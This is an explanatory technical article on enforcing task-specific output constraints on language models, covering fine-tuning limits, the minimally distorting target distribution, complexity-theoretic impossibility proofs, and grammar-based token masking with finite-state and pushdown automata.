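# Enforcing Task-Specific Output Constraints on Language Models Without Retraining

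## What an output constraint is and where it can be enforced

An output constraint is a rule that every acceptable output of a language model must satisfy in a given task. A program that books meetings needs a JSON object, which is data written in a plain-text format that programs can exchange. A program that sorts customer mail needs one label from a fixed list. A health service may need messages that never contain a diagnosis. Developers can train the model further for each task, which is called fine-tuning. They can also enforce the rule without retraining, by instructing the model, limiting what it can write at each step, or checking the result. Whether these methods can replace fine-tuning depends on how reliably they enforce the rule, what else they change in the output, and what resources they require.

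### How a language model produces text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities make up the next-token distribution. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end token or the text reaches a length limit.

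The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, one number $u_i$ per token. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Softmax converts logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Every token keeps some probability because an exponential is never zero.

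Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here "all", so it gives the same continuation every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. The program divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. Both methods choose each token without accounting for how the text will end, which makes rules harder to follow because most rules apply to the whole text.

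### The constraint as a yes-or-no test

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, write a constraint as a function $b(y)$ that is 1 if the finished output $y$ satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. A checker is the program or model that computes $b(y)$. Some checkers can also determine whether an unfinished text has any continuation that would pass.

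Keeping the rule is easy if nothing else matters. A system that returned the same valid sentence to every request would never break it. Kim and colleagues therefore add a second demand, that the system distort the original model as little as possible, and one distribution meets both:

$$g(y) = \frac{a(y)\,b(y)}{Z}$$

In this formula, $a(y)$ is the probability that the original model assigns to the output $y$, and $Z$ is the total probability of all outputs that pass the test. $Z$ is also the acceptance rate, the chance that a single unconstrained output passes. The target distribution $g$ is the model's own distribution restricted to outputs that pass and rescaled to sum to one.

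Suppose the output is a single word from the four-word vocabulary and the rule bans "all". The other three words have a total probability of 0.56, which is the acceptance rate. Dividing each word's probability by 0.56 gives 0.59 for "the", 0.27 for "your" and 0.14 for "that", and keeps their relative proportions the same. A system that always wrote "your" would obey the ban equally well but lose the rest of the distribution.

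### Four kinds of constraint

*We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 51 professionals at one large technology company in 2023 and collected 134 use cases for output constraints. Most fall into four kinds, which differ mainly in what a checker has to do.

Format constraints specify the form of the output. For example, one respondent wanted quiz questions as JSON objects with fields for the question, the correct answer and the incorrect answers. Developers usually write such constraints in JSON Schema, a standard language for specifying the fields, types and values an object must have. For other formal languages, such as database query languages, they can use a grammar, a finite set of rules that defines the permitted strings. Length limits are also format constraints, since a program can check them by counting words.

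A second group of rules limits the answer to certain values, such as a date in a set format or one of five sentiment labels for a review. Respondents who wanted a label usually wanted only the label. If the model adds an explanation after "Positive", it can break the code that reads the answer.

Wording constraints require or ban particular strings. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, a paper on IBM's open-source toolkit for controlling model behaviour, use a test prompt that asks for a meeting invitation containing the words "correlated" and "experiencing" and no commas at all. (It must also run to at least 500 words, so one request can carry several kinds of rule.)

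Constraints on meaning or conduct are harder to check. No list of forbidden strings captures "Give no medical advice", because whether a text breaks that rule depends on what the text means. The checker is usually another model or a person, and either can be wrong, so the value of $b(y)$ is itself uncertain.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the widely used IFEval benchmark, lists 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, but warns that very few instructions are free of edge cases. Constraints can also be sorted in other ways, such as the content, format, language and length categories in *MulDimIF* (2025). Sorting them by what a checker must do is more useful for enforcement, because some methods work for rules that a program can test at every token but not for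 rules about meaning.

Some rules fall outside the definition because no test on $y$ can determine whether the model followed them. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) separates rules that a reader can verify from a conversation, such as a ban on personal legal advice, from rules that a reader can't, such as "must log all interactions to database". *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that the text also doesn't show whether a model obeyed an instruction to read each file individually.

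Not every rule has to be followed exactly. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, most respondents expected an exact match for structure, labels and included or excluded terms, but would accept an approximate one for length and style.

### Where a rule can act

A small example runs through all the places where a developer can intervene. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the company's guide to a feature of its programming interface, starts from the message "Alice and Bob are going to a science fair on Friday." The application needs an event with a name, a date and a list of participants:

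```
{"name": "Science fair", "date": "Friday", "participants": ["Alice", "Bob"]}
```

The test $b(y)$ returns 1 if the text parses as JSON and contains exactly these three fields, with strings in the first two and a list of strings in the third.

Fine-tuning acts on the weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The developer either collects messages paired with correct event objects and trains the model to imitate them, or lets the model write objects and rewards the ones that meet the constraint. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, describes such a reward, which is 1 if the output follows every checkable instruction in the prompt and 0 otherwise. Training can change all the weights, or leave them fixed and fit an adapter, a small set of extra weights, as in the LoRA method. Afterwards, the model may produce the object from the science fair message alone,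 without an instruction.

The prompt is the text that the model receives before it starts to write. For the calendar task, the developer writes "Extract the event information", names the three fields, and may add a couple of worked examples. These instructions often go into a system prompt, which the application places before the user's text. Prompting changes the model's next-token distributions by changing its context, without changing its weights.

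Software can enforce a constraint as the model generates each token. Masking, also called constrained decoding, sets the probability of every forbidden next token to zero and rescales the rest. The calendar object has to open with a brace, so masking rules out "Sure" and "Here" at the first step. After `"date":`, it allows only tokens that can begin a quoted string. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) describes a loop with three steps: build a mask from the current state of the constraint, have the model choose one of the valid tokens, and use that token to update the state.

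Two other methods work at the same point. A guide model is a second, usually smaller model that adjusts the main model's next-token distribution. For example, a guide model trained on event objects could raise the probability of tokens that lead towards a well-formed event. Weighted sampling, whose main form is sequential Monte Carlo, generates several partial calendar objects in parallel and weights, copies or drops them so that the remaining objects approach the target distribution.

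The last place to enforce the constraint is the finished text. The application parses the object, and if the participants are missing, it can discard the output and generate new ones until one passes, which is called rejection sampling. It can also send the error back to the model and ask for a repair.

Rules about a model's conduct often need a final check on its output as well as a prompt. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a medical dialogue system whose prompt forbids individualized medical advice. A second component screens each message before the patient sees it and revises any that contain such advice, making at most three attempts per turn.

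Miehling and colleagues list similar places to intervene in a model and add one more, its internal activations, which some methods shift while the model runs. These methods strengthen or weaken a tendency but don't check the text, so they are closer to a prompt than to a mask.

A developer's choice among these options depends on their access to the model. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods that act on token choices generally need the logits or the next-token distribution. Methods that work on whole outputs can treat the model as a black box. If a model's weights are public, developers can use all of these options. Customers of a closed model can always write prompts and check results, but they can mask tokens or fine-tune only if the provider offers it.

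### Three standards of comparison

Kim and colleagues ask whether a method can guarantee that outputs follow the rule while preserving the model's original distribution, all with limited overhead. Slightly broader versions of these three criteria can serve to compare any two methods.

Compliance on JSON tasks is usually measured by schema validity, the share of outputs that parse and satisfy the schema, whether or not their content is correct. A high measured rate does not guarantee that every future output will comply. If 1,000 independent outputs all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. For a service handling a million requests a day, that would be about 3,000 invalid outputs daily.

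**How far the model's other behaviour is disturbed.** A calendar object that gives the day of Alice and Bob's fair as "Thursday" passes the schema even if the day is wrong. Answer accuracy, the share of outputs whose content is right, must therefore be measured separately from schema compliance. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a benchmark study of small models, records both for each output. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81, for which the object `{"answer": "27"}` is well formed but wrong, because x is 14.

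Theorists measure disturbance on the distribution itself, most often with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,a) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{a(y)}$$

It is zero when the new distribution $p$ equals the original $a$, and it grows as $p$ moves away from $a$. In the four-word example, the target distribution scores log(1/0.56), or about 0.58, the lowest value any system obeying the ban can reach. The system that always writes "your" scores about 1.90. Closeness to the original model is only a proxy for quality. As Reddy and colleagues observe, a method usually can't measure how useful an answer is while generating it, so it stays close to the model instead, which is only as good a guide as the model's own answers. Enforcing a constraint can also change behavior outside the task, for instance when a model tuned for calendar objects starts to answer ordinary questions differently.

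Enforcing an output constraint can require setup for each task (training examples, training runs, schemas and prompt-writing) and can add overhead to every request (extra tokens, repeated calls and delay). Fine-tuning mostly requires setup, while retrying mostly adds overhead. Rejection sampling with acceptance rate $Z$ needs $1/Z$ attempts on average, which is fewer than two when $Z = 0.56$ and 100 when $Z = 0.01$.

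Upkeep adds to the cost of fine-tuning for each task. Under OpenAI's published retirement schedule, fine-tuned versions of a model shut down together with the base model. GPT-4.1 shuts down on January 14, 2027, and from January 6 even active customers can no longer start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs. A team that tuned GPT-4.1 to write calendar objects will have to redo the work on another model or switch to another method.

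### What proofs, experiments and service records can show

A proof covers every prompt and every output, including those nobody has tried, as long as its assumptions hold. One theorem of Kim and colleagues assumes P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. A theorem about completed JSON objects does not apply when the text hits its length limit halfway through. OpenAI lists this, along with refusals on safety grounds, among the cases in which an output may not match the schema. A worst-case theorem also does not give the failure rate on ordinary requests.

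Controlled experiments supply such rates. *The Constraint Tax*, for example, keeps the problems fixed and varies only how the output is controlled, from a plain prompt to a strict schema, so a difference in accuracy points to the method of control. But its problems include narrow tasks such as counting balls in a box and joining the last letters of words, and results from small models on these tasks may not carry over to a large model reading contracts.

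Service records are the manuals, prices, retirement schedules and incident reports that providers and their customers produce in the course of business. They are good evidence of what developers can buy and of failures that the provider admits, but they seldom include a comparison group, and the provider chooses what to publish. OpenAI's retirement schedule shows that a tuned model expires with its base model, but it has no figures on how well those tuned models kept to their formats.

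## Proofs about what fine-tuning can and cannot exclude

Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce a model's logits, but it keeps the softmax, which gives every token a positive probability. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that bans the token "bad". A developer samples many texts from the original model, deletes those that contain "bad", and trains the model on the rest. The tuned model writes "bad" less often, but the token still has a positive probability at every step, so any text that the original model could write remains possible. Training with rewards has the same limit because it also changes only the logits.

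Fine-tuning on filtered texts is also an inefficient way to teach a model to avoid a word. The texts contain no examples of "bad" marked as wrong, so the model can learn only from the word's absence, and Kim and colleagues expect that pushing the word's probability far down would take a huge dataset. A rule that requires a word should be easier to teach, since every training text contains an example.

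The argument concerns the output layer, not training itself. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains the softmax as the solution to an optimisation problem that rewards both high-scoring tokens and entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. The slope of the entropy term becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero, so no probability in the solution reaches zero. Replacing entropy with a quadratic term gives a function called sparsemax, which assigns low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) samples text from models with a related family of output layers, entmax. These layers were slower than softmax for vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, and *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) offers a faster variant. A model with such a layer can learn to give some tokens exactly zero probability, but its training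 doesn't ensure that it does so for the forbidden tokens in every context.

### What a small probability amounts to

Suppose a tuned model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing a forbidden token at each step. Over an output of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{500}\approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5 percent. A service with a million requests a day would produce about 5,000 faulty outputs. To get down to one a day at the same length, the chance per token would have to fall to about 2 in a billion.

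This calculation assumes that the program samples from the full next-token distribution, but many programs don't. Greedy decoding in practice never picks a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold $p$. At a threshold of 0.95, a token that unlikely is kept only if at least 5,000 tokens are no more likely than it is, which requires a very flat distribution.

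Top-k sampling gives less protection because it always keeps a fixed number of tokens. For example, when only a comma or a closing brace can come next in a JSON object, keeping the 50 most likely tokens leaves dozens that break the format.

A non-zero probability therefore need not produce a violation. But truncation is itself applied when the model runs, and it selects tokens by likelihood rather than by the rule. It removes unlikely tokens that the rule permits and keeps a forbidden token that an unusual prompt has made likely. Such prompts exist, at least in theory. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves within a formal framework that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompts will trigger it, with a probability that grows with the prompt's length, so a violation rate measured on ordinary requests does not limit the rate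 on hostile ones.

Further training can also bring a suppressed output back. According to *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), fine-tuning a model again changes its fit to each dataset it previously learned from in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. A model would then lose a format learned from a few thousand examples sooner than behavior learned from a much larger general corpus. The paper's broader idea, that this elasticity makes models resist alignment, is a conjecture.

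### The least disturbed distribution that keeps the rule

Of all the distributions that keep the rule, the target distribution $g(y) = a(y)b(y)/Z$ disturbs the original model least, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $p$ be the output distribution of any system that always obeys the rule. Wherever $p(y)$ is positive, $b(y)$ equals 1, and there $a(y) = Z\,g(y)$. Substituting this into the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives

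$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,a)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{Z\,g(y)}=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g)+\log\frac{1}{Z}$$

The last term is the same for every system that obeys the rule. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $g$, so $g$ is the unique minimum. In the four-word example, the system that always writes "your" scores 1.90, of which 0.58 comes from the ban itself and 1.32 is needless distortion.

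The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. If the original model ever breaks the rule, $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,p)$ is infinite for every system that never breaks it, so it can't be used to rank those systems.

Because $g$ keeps the relative odds of permitted outputs, it doesn't distort the knowledge encoded in the model's probabilities. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence with "Africa". If both sentences pass the test, the first is still exactly 100 times more likely under $g$, whereas another system could obey the rule perfectly and reverse those odds.

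Reward training can approach this target. In its standard form, it maximises the average reward minus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the divergence from the original model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to this problem, which multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales. If the reward is simply $b(y)$, the solution is

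$$\pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{a(y)\,e^{b(y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}a(y')\,e^{b(y')/\lambda}}$$

Permitted outputs keep their odds relative to each other, and the odds of a forbidden output relative to a permitted one fall by a factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$. If the original model breaks the rule 10 percent of the time, the optimum at $\lambda = 1$ still breaks it 3.9 percent of the time. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the rate is about 5 in a million.

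As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, this solution approaches $g$. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes the same limit for rewards in general, where weakening the penalty drives the probability of every response with less than the maximum reward towards zero. With any fixed penalty, though, these probabilities stay above zero. A lemma in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the reason. Moving a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ back onto an excluded output lowers the reward by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, but it lowers the penalty by an amount that shrinks more slowly than $\varepsilon$. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the penalty falls by more than the reward does, so a distribution that excludes the output completely can't be the optimum.

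Actual training runs may not reach the optimum. In tests on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that three common training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well below the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) also notes that some successful recipes for training reasoning models, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, omit the penalty. Without it, the lemma no longer applies, but training also stops pulling the model towards $g$, so a model that always writes the same valid sentence earns the full reward.

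### Why no fast model can always match the target

The main theorem of Kim and colleagues shows that, if P ≠ NP, training a model to match $g$ is not a general solution, even if the model can produce exact zeros and so avoids the softmax argument. Under that assumption, there are a polynomial-time model $a$ and a polynomial-time test $b$ for which no polynomial-time autoregressive model has the distribution $g$. An autoregressive model writes one token after another. Polynomial time means that the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length, which is true of all standard language model architectures.

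The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3SAT. A puzzle consists of several conditions on variables that can be true (1) or false (0), and a solution makes all the conditions hold at once. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but if P ≠ NP, no fast method can decide for every puzzle whether a solution exists. Kim and colleagues consider texts that state a puzzle and then propose a solution:

```
x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 ; ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 # 1 1 0
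```

Here ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", a semicolon separates the conditions, and the digits after # are the proposed values of the three variables. The values 1 1 0 satisfy both conditions, while 0 1 0 would fail the first.

The original model $a$ can be very simple, since it only has to give nonzero probability to every well-formed pair of a puzzle and a proposed solution, whether or not the solution is correct. The test $b$ accepts a text if it has the proper form and the solution works. A short program can check both quickly. The target $g$ then gives nonzero probability to exactly the pairs with correct solutions, so a puzzle that has no solution has zero probability under $g$, even as the opening of a text.

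Now suppose that a fast autoregressive model $a'$ matched $g$. We could then decide whether a puzzle has a solution by multiplying the probabilities that $a'$ gives to each of the puzzle's tokens in turn. The product would be positive if a solution exists and zero otherwise. This would take polynomial time, which contradicts P ≠ NP.

This proof doesn't use the softmax. Kim and colleagues define an autoregressive model as one that passes finite scores through a softmax, and for such a model the softmax argument alone rules out an exact match whenever the original model can break the rule. The proof goes further by also covering models that produce exact zeros, including any masked decoder whose masks take polynomial time to compute. Masking can keep the forbidden tokens out, with some distortion, but it can't match $g$ in every case either, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer masking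 to fine-tuning.

Rejection sampling is not covered by the theorem because it has no fixed limit on its running time. Applied to the original model, it reproduces $g$ exactly, but the average number of attempts, $1/Z$, can be very large. If a prompt contains a puzzle with 50 variables and a single solution, a model that guesses at random needs about $10^{15}$ attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that a strict guarantee with little distortion requires a sampling procedure at run time. Their system, GUARD, applies rejection sampling to a tuned model.

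### Larger models and approximate matches

The theorem does not rule out training a larger model for longer texts or settling for an approximate match. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021), which inspired the theorem, had already addressed both possibilities. It uses a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, roughly that hard problems stay hard even for a program that can consult a table of stored numbers for each input length, as long as the table's size grows only polynomially. A model's trained weights are such a table. Under this assumption, the model's size or running time would have to grow faster than any polynomial, however much data and computation went into training.

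Lin and colleagues prove that for some easily computed distributions, no compact and fast model can even estimate all the next-token probabilities to within any constant factor. They also prove that, for their hard example, any compact and fast model that gives every valid text a positive probability will give some invalid text a probability at least as high as that of some valid one. Tuning such a model therefore cannot make a probability cut-off separate all the valid texts from all the invalid ones.

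These proofs concern models that can compute their next-token probabilities quickly. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov et al., 2026) extends the limit to any program that writes from left to right, even one that can only draw tokens and can't give their probabilities. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions $f$ that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography rests on the same assumption. The program must output $f(x)$ followed by $x$, where $x$ consists of $n$ random bits. This is the target distribution when the model writes $2n$ random bits and the test accepts them if the first half equals $f$ of the second half.

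Arnon and colleagues show that every efficient left-to-right sampler without hidden memory has a divergence of more than $\log n$ from this distribution. If one came closer, a codebreaker could give it $f(x)$ as the opening and have it generate the rest, which would be a correct inverse at least one time in $n$. This result therefore rules out the possibility, left open by the theorem of Kim and colleagues, that the failure is confined to a few exceptional puzzles.

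The order of writing matters because a program that can insert tokens anywhere can choose $x$ first and then put $f(x)$ in front of it. Lin and colleagues show that a model can similarly escape their limit by first writing text that the reader never sees. For a puzzle, it could pick the solution there and then construct conditions that fit. A small amount of hidden memory is not enough, since Arnon and colleagues prove that a sampler without memory can imitate one with $k$ hidden bits if its size grows by about $2^k$. Choosing the solution first also doesn't help when the user's prompt already contains the puzzle, because the model then has to solve that puzzle.

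### Ordinary rules and the case for training

These theorems show that some combinations of model and rule are hard, but none of them concerns calendar objects or sentiment labels. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most easily checked sets of texts are hard in this way. Other combinations are easy. If the rule only fixes how the output begins, the program can write the required opening itself and let the model continue, which gives exactly $g$. Kim and colleagues also point to n-gram models, an older type that predicts each token from the last few. These models have a finite number of states, so for simple rules about words a program can combine the model and the rule into a new model that samples from $g$ directly. Neural models don't have a finite number of states. Kim and colleagues know of no way to turn a neural model into one that matches $g$, even when the rule only bans one token,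 but they have no proof that it's impossible.

A simple rule can still produce a hard target, because the difficulty can come from the original model. Suppose that model ended each puzzle and proposed solution with a correct verdict, "valid" or "invalid". A rule that only required the last word to be "valid" would then produce the same hard target as before.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a positive result about training recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a working memory forward. Minimising the ordinary next-token training loss yields, with probability at least 0.9, a model whose output over any $k$ tokens is nearly indistinguishable from the training data. No test by a network of limited size and running time can separate the two by more than a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. A format checker can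 serve as such a test, so if all the training texts obey a rule that a small network can check within $k$ tokens, the model breaks the rule at an average rate of at most $\varepsilon$, even though the training procedure is not given the rule.

The proof works by contradiction. If a test could tell the model's output from the training data, reducing the probability of the outputs it flags would lower the training loss. So if a model's loss has almost stopped falling as its size increases, there is little left for such a test to detect.

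This is consistent with the impossibility results, because $\varepsilon$ is never zero and the theorem's bounds on model size and running time grow quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound on model size by 16. The bound on running time grows exponentially with $k/\varepsilon^2$, and that ratio is already a million for 100 tokens and a margin of 1 percent. Cao and Vempala themselves include a case in which left-to-right models fail, the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", extended to ever larger numbers. Their theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at a given model size. Its error rate is an average over openings drawn from the training data, so it doesn't limit violations after a prompt unlike anything in that data.

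## Proofs about masking forbidden tokens

Fine-tuning can make a forbidden token unlikely, but masking makes it impossible. At each step, the masking program finds the permitted tokens from a state, which records how far the text has progressed through the rule. If $p$ is the model's next-token distribution and $A(w)$ is the set of tokens permitted after the text $w$, the program samples from the masked distribution

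$$q(v\mid w)=\frac{p(v\mid w)}{m(w)}\quad\text{for } v\in A(w),\qquad m(w)=\sum_{u\in A(w)}p(u\mid w)$$

and zero for all other tokens. The sum $m(w)$ is the permitted mass, the share of probability that the mask leaves in place. In practice, the program replaces the logits of forbidden tokens with minus infinity before the softmax.

A correct mask permits a token if at least one continuation after it leads to an output that satisfies the constraint. It permits the end token only if the text already satisfies the constraint.

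Koo and colleagues use the regular expression `(foo)+d` as a small example. It stands for one or more copies of "foo" followed by a "d", so "food" and "foofood" match. A finite-state automaton can check it. This is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one state to another as it reads each character. With a toy vocabulary of `f`, `o`, `foo`, `d` and `food`, the mask comes from this table:

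| State | Permitted tokens and the states they lead to |
|---|---|
| 0, nothing written | `f` → 1, `foo` → 3, `food` → 4 |
| 1, after "f" | `o` → 2 |
| 2, after "fo" | `o` → 3 |
| 3, after "foo" | `f` → 1, `foo` → 3, `d` → 4, `food` → 4 |
| 4, after the final "d" | end token |

Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.3 for `foo`, 0.1 for `f`, 0.1 for `food`, and 0.5 for `o` and `d` together. The permitted mass is 0.5, so the mask doubles the first three to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the program then samples `foo`, it moves to state 3 and looks up the next row.

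### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

The table is easy to build for five tokens, but the tokens in real vocabularies rarely match a formal language's symbols. A parser reads the call `foo(x="bar")` as the six symbols `foo`, `(`, `x`, `=`, `"bar"` and `)`. According to Koo and colleagues, a language model might write it as `foo(`, `x="`, `ba`, `r` and `")`. The token `x="` contains a variable name, an equals sign and the start of a string, so the mask has to check all three in one step.

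A simple program might avoid the problem by permitting only tokens that match a single symbol. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) shows that this can change what a model writes in JSON. Models often assign high probability to bridge tokens, which span several symbols, such as a space joined to a quotation mark. If the mask forbids these tokens, the model has to spell the same object in pieces to which it assigns low probability. The output is still valid JSON, but the model generates the rest of the text from an unusual beginning.

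Koo and colleagues solve this with a finite-state transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads input. Their detokenizing transducer has a central state with one loop per token, which reads the token and writes its characters. They compose it with the rule's character automaton, so that the transducer's output becomes the automaton's input, and get a single automaton that reads tokens. The table above shows this automaton for `(foo)+d`. The token `food` has its own entries even though it covers a copy of "foo" and the final "d", and "foo" can appear as one token or as `f`, `o`, `o`.

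Developers can prepare the transducer once for each model because it depends only on the model's vocabulary, and they can reuse the character automaton across models because it depends only on the rule. Free text is a practical difficulty because almost every token is permitted, so a state may need over 100,000 entries. Koo and colleagues handle such states with shared masks computed in advance.

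Tokenization also matters when the rule allows only one continuation. After `{"name": "Maria"`, a schema with fixed field order may allow only `, "age":`. A program can write these characters without running the model, but it still has to divide them into tokens. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) splits them as the model's own tokenizer would, because the model was trained only on that split.

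### What automata and grammars can express

Finite-state automata can recognize any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a regular expression can describe. Examples include fixed lists of labels, date formats and required phrases. Any finite set of strings is regular, so a program can also force an answer to be a quotation from a given document. The answers that satisfy the IBM test prompt described earlier, which requires two specific words, bans commas and sets a minimum of 500 words, also form a regular language. Its automaton needs more than ten thousand states, though, because it must track the word count and the progress through both required words together.

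A finite-state automaton can't match brackets nested to any depth, because it would need a separate state for every possible number of open brackets. A pushdown automaton adds a memory called a stack. It puts an item on the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. Koo and colleagues compose the same detokenizing transducer with a pushdown automaton, so a single token such as `]]` removes two items from the stack.

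Pushdown automata in general recognise the context-free languages. Koo and colleagues use only deterministic ones, which never have a choice between two moves. These recognise only the deterministic context-free languages, a smaller class that still covers the syntax of most programming languages. There is no general method for turning a nondeterministic pushdown automaton into a deterministic one, so their system reports an error and the user has to rewrite the grammar. No rewrite works for some languages, such as the set of all palindromes, where a machine reading from left to right can't tell when it has reached the middle.

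JSON as a whole is context-free, since lists can contain lists to any depth. Koo and colleagues point out that the JSON objects that fit a particular schema form a regular language, because the schema limits the nesting. This assumes that the schema doesn't refer to itself. A schema for a family tree, in which each person has a list of children who are also persons, allows unlimited nesting and needs a stack. Asadulaev's program caps its stack at 64 entries. Any such cap, or a limit on the length of the output, makes the language regular. For example, strings of $n$ opening brackets followed by $n$ closing ones form a regular language if the output has at most 100 characters, because $n$ can't exceed 50. Even then, a stack is usually much more compact than the equivalent table of states.

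Neither kind of automaton can enforce some simple rules. If a calendar object has an `organizer` field that must repeat the first participant's name, and names can have any length, no context-free grammar can enforce the match. A stack returns its items in reverse order, so it suits matching brackets but not checking copies. The same limit applies to a `total` field that must equal the sum of two prices. A length limit makes these rules regular in principle, but the automaton would need a separate state for every possible name or price. A program can enforce them without a grammar if it has a checker for unfinished text. Rules about meaning, such as a ban on medical advice, have no exact test on characters.

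### The guarantee

Every masked output that reaches the end token satisfies the constraint. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove this in a few lines in *Attention Meets Reachability*. After each chosen token, the text can still be completed validly, and the end token is available only once the text is valid. The proof doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it also holds for hostile prompts.

The proof doesn't show that the output will ever reach the end token. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes the guarantee as one about the decoding procedure, "not about termination or semantic correctness". For example, if the text must contain "correlated", any unfinished text can still be extended to include it, so the mask blocks only the end token. A model that never generates the word keeps writing until it reaches the length limit.

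An output cut off by the length limit is often invalid. To prevent this, Asadulaev's program calculates the smallest number of tokens needed to finish from each state and permits a token only if a valid ending would still fit afterwards. He proves that this rule keeps every output valid whenever the limit leaves room for a valid output, and that any less restrictive rule would allow some invalid outputs. In his tests with tight limits, all 90 outputs were valid with the rule and 3 of 90 without it. A description may still have to stop mid-sentence to make room for the closing brace.

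A program can also run out of permitted tokens. Suppose the toy vocabulary had no `o`. The text "f" would still be the start of "food", but no token could follow it. A program that checks only characters would write `f` and get stuck. The mask must therefore exclude tokens that lead to dead ends. Truncated sampling can also leave no permitted tokens. If the program keeps only the 50 most likely tokens before it applies the mask, the mask may forbid all 50.

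The mask may also enforce a weaker rule than the developer intended. For example, JSON Schema can require the items in a list to be unique. If the software that converts the schema into a grammar ignores this requirement, the mask permits `"participants": ["Alice", "Alice"]`, which matches the grammar but violates the schema.

### Checking the masking software

The guarantee also assumes that the program computes the right mask. For full grammars, most programs divide this work between a lexer, which groups characters into symbols, and a parser, which checks the order of the symbols. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) gives an example with two symbols. B is an "a" followed by one or more "b"s, C is an "a" followed by one or more "c"s, and the grammar requires B and C to alternate, starting with B. The token `aba` completes a B and starts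 another symbol, which the lexer alone cannot identify as B or C. The parser accepts only a C there, so the mask permits `aba` at the start and then only `c`.

Running the lexer and parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step would be far too slow. GreatGramma, a program by Park and colleagues, instead uses the transducer of Koo and colleagues to prepare a table beforehand. The table lists the symbol sequences that each token can produce from each lexer state. While the model writes, the program only has to check which of these sequences the parser accepts. Such shortcuts are a common source of errors. Park and colleagues found that some existing programs masked permitted tokens or never finished preparing simple grammars.

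In *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that a version of GreatGramma is correct. They showed that the program permits a token exactly when some sequence of later tokens completes a valid output, and permits the end token exactly when the text is already valid.

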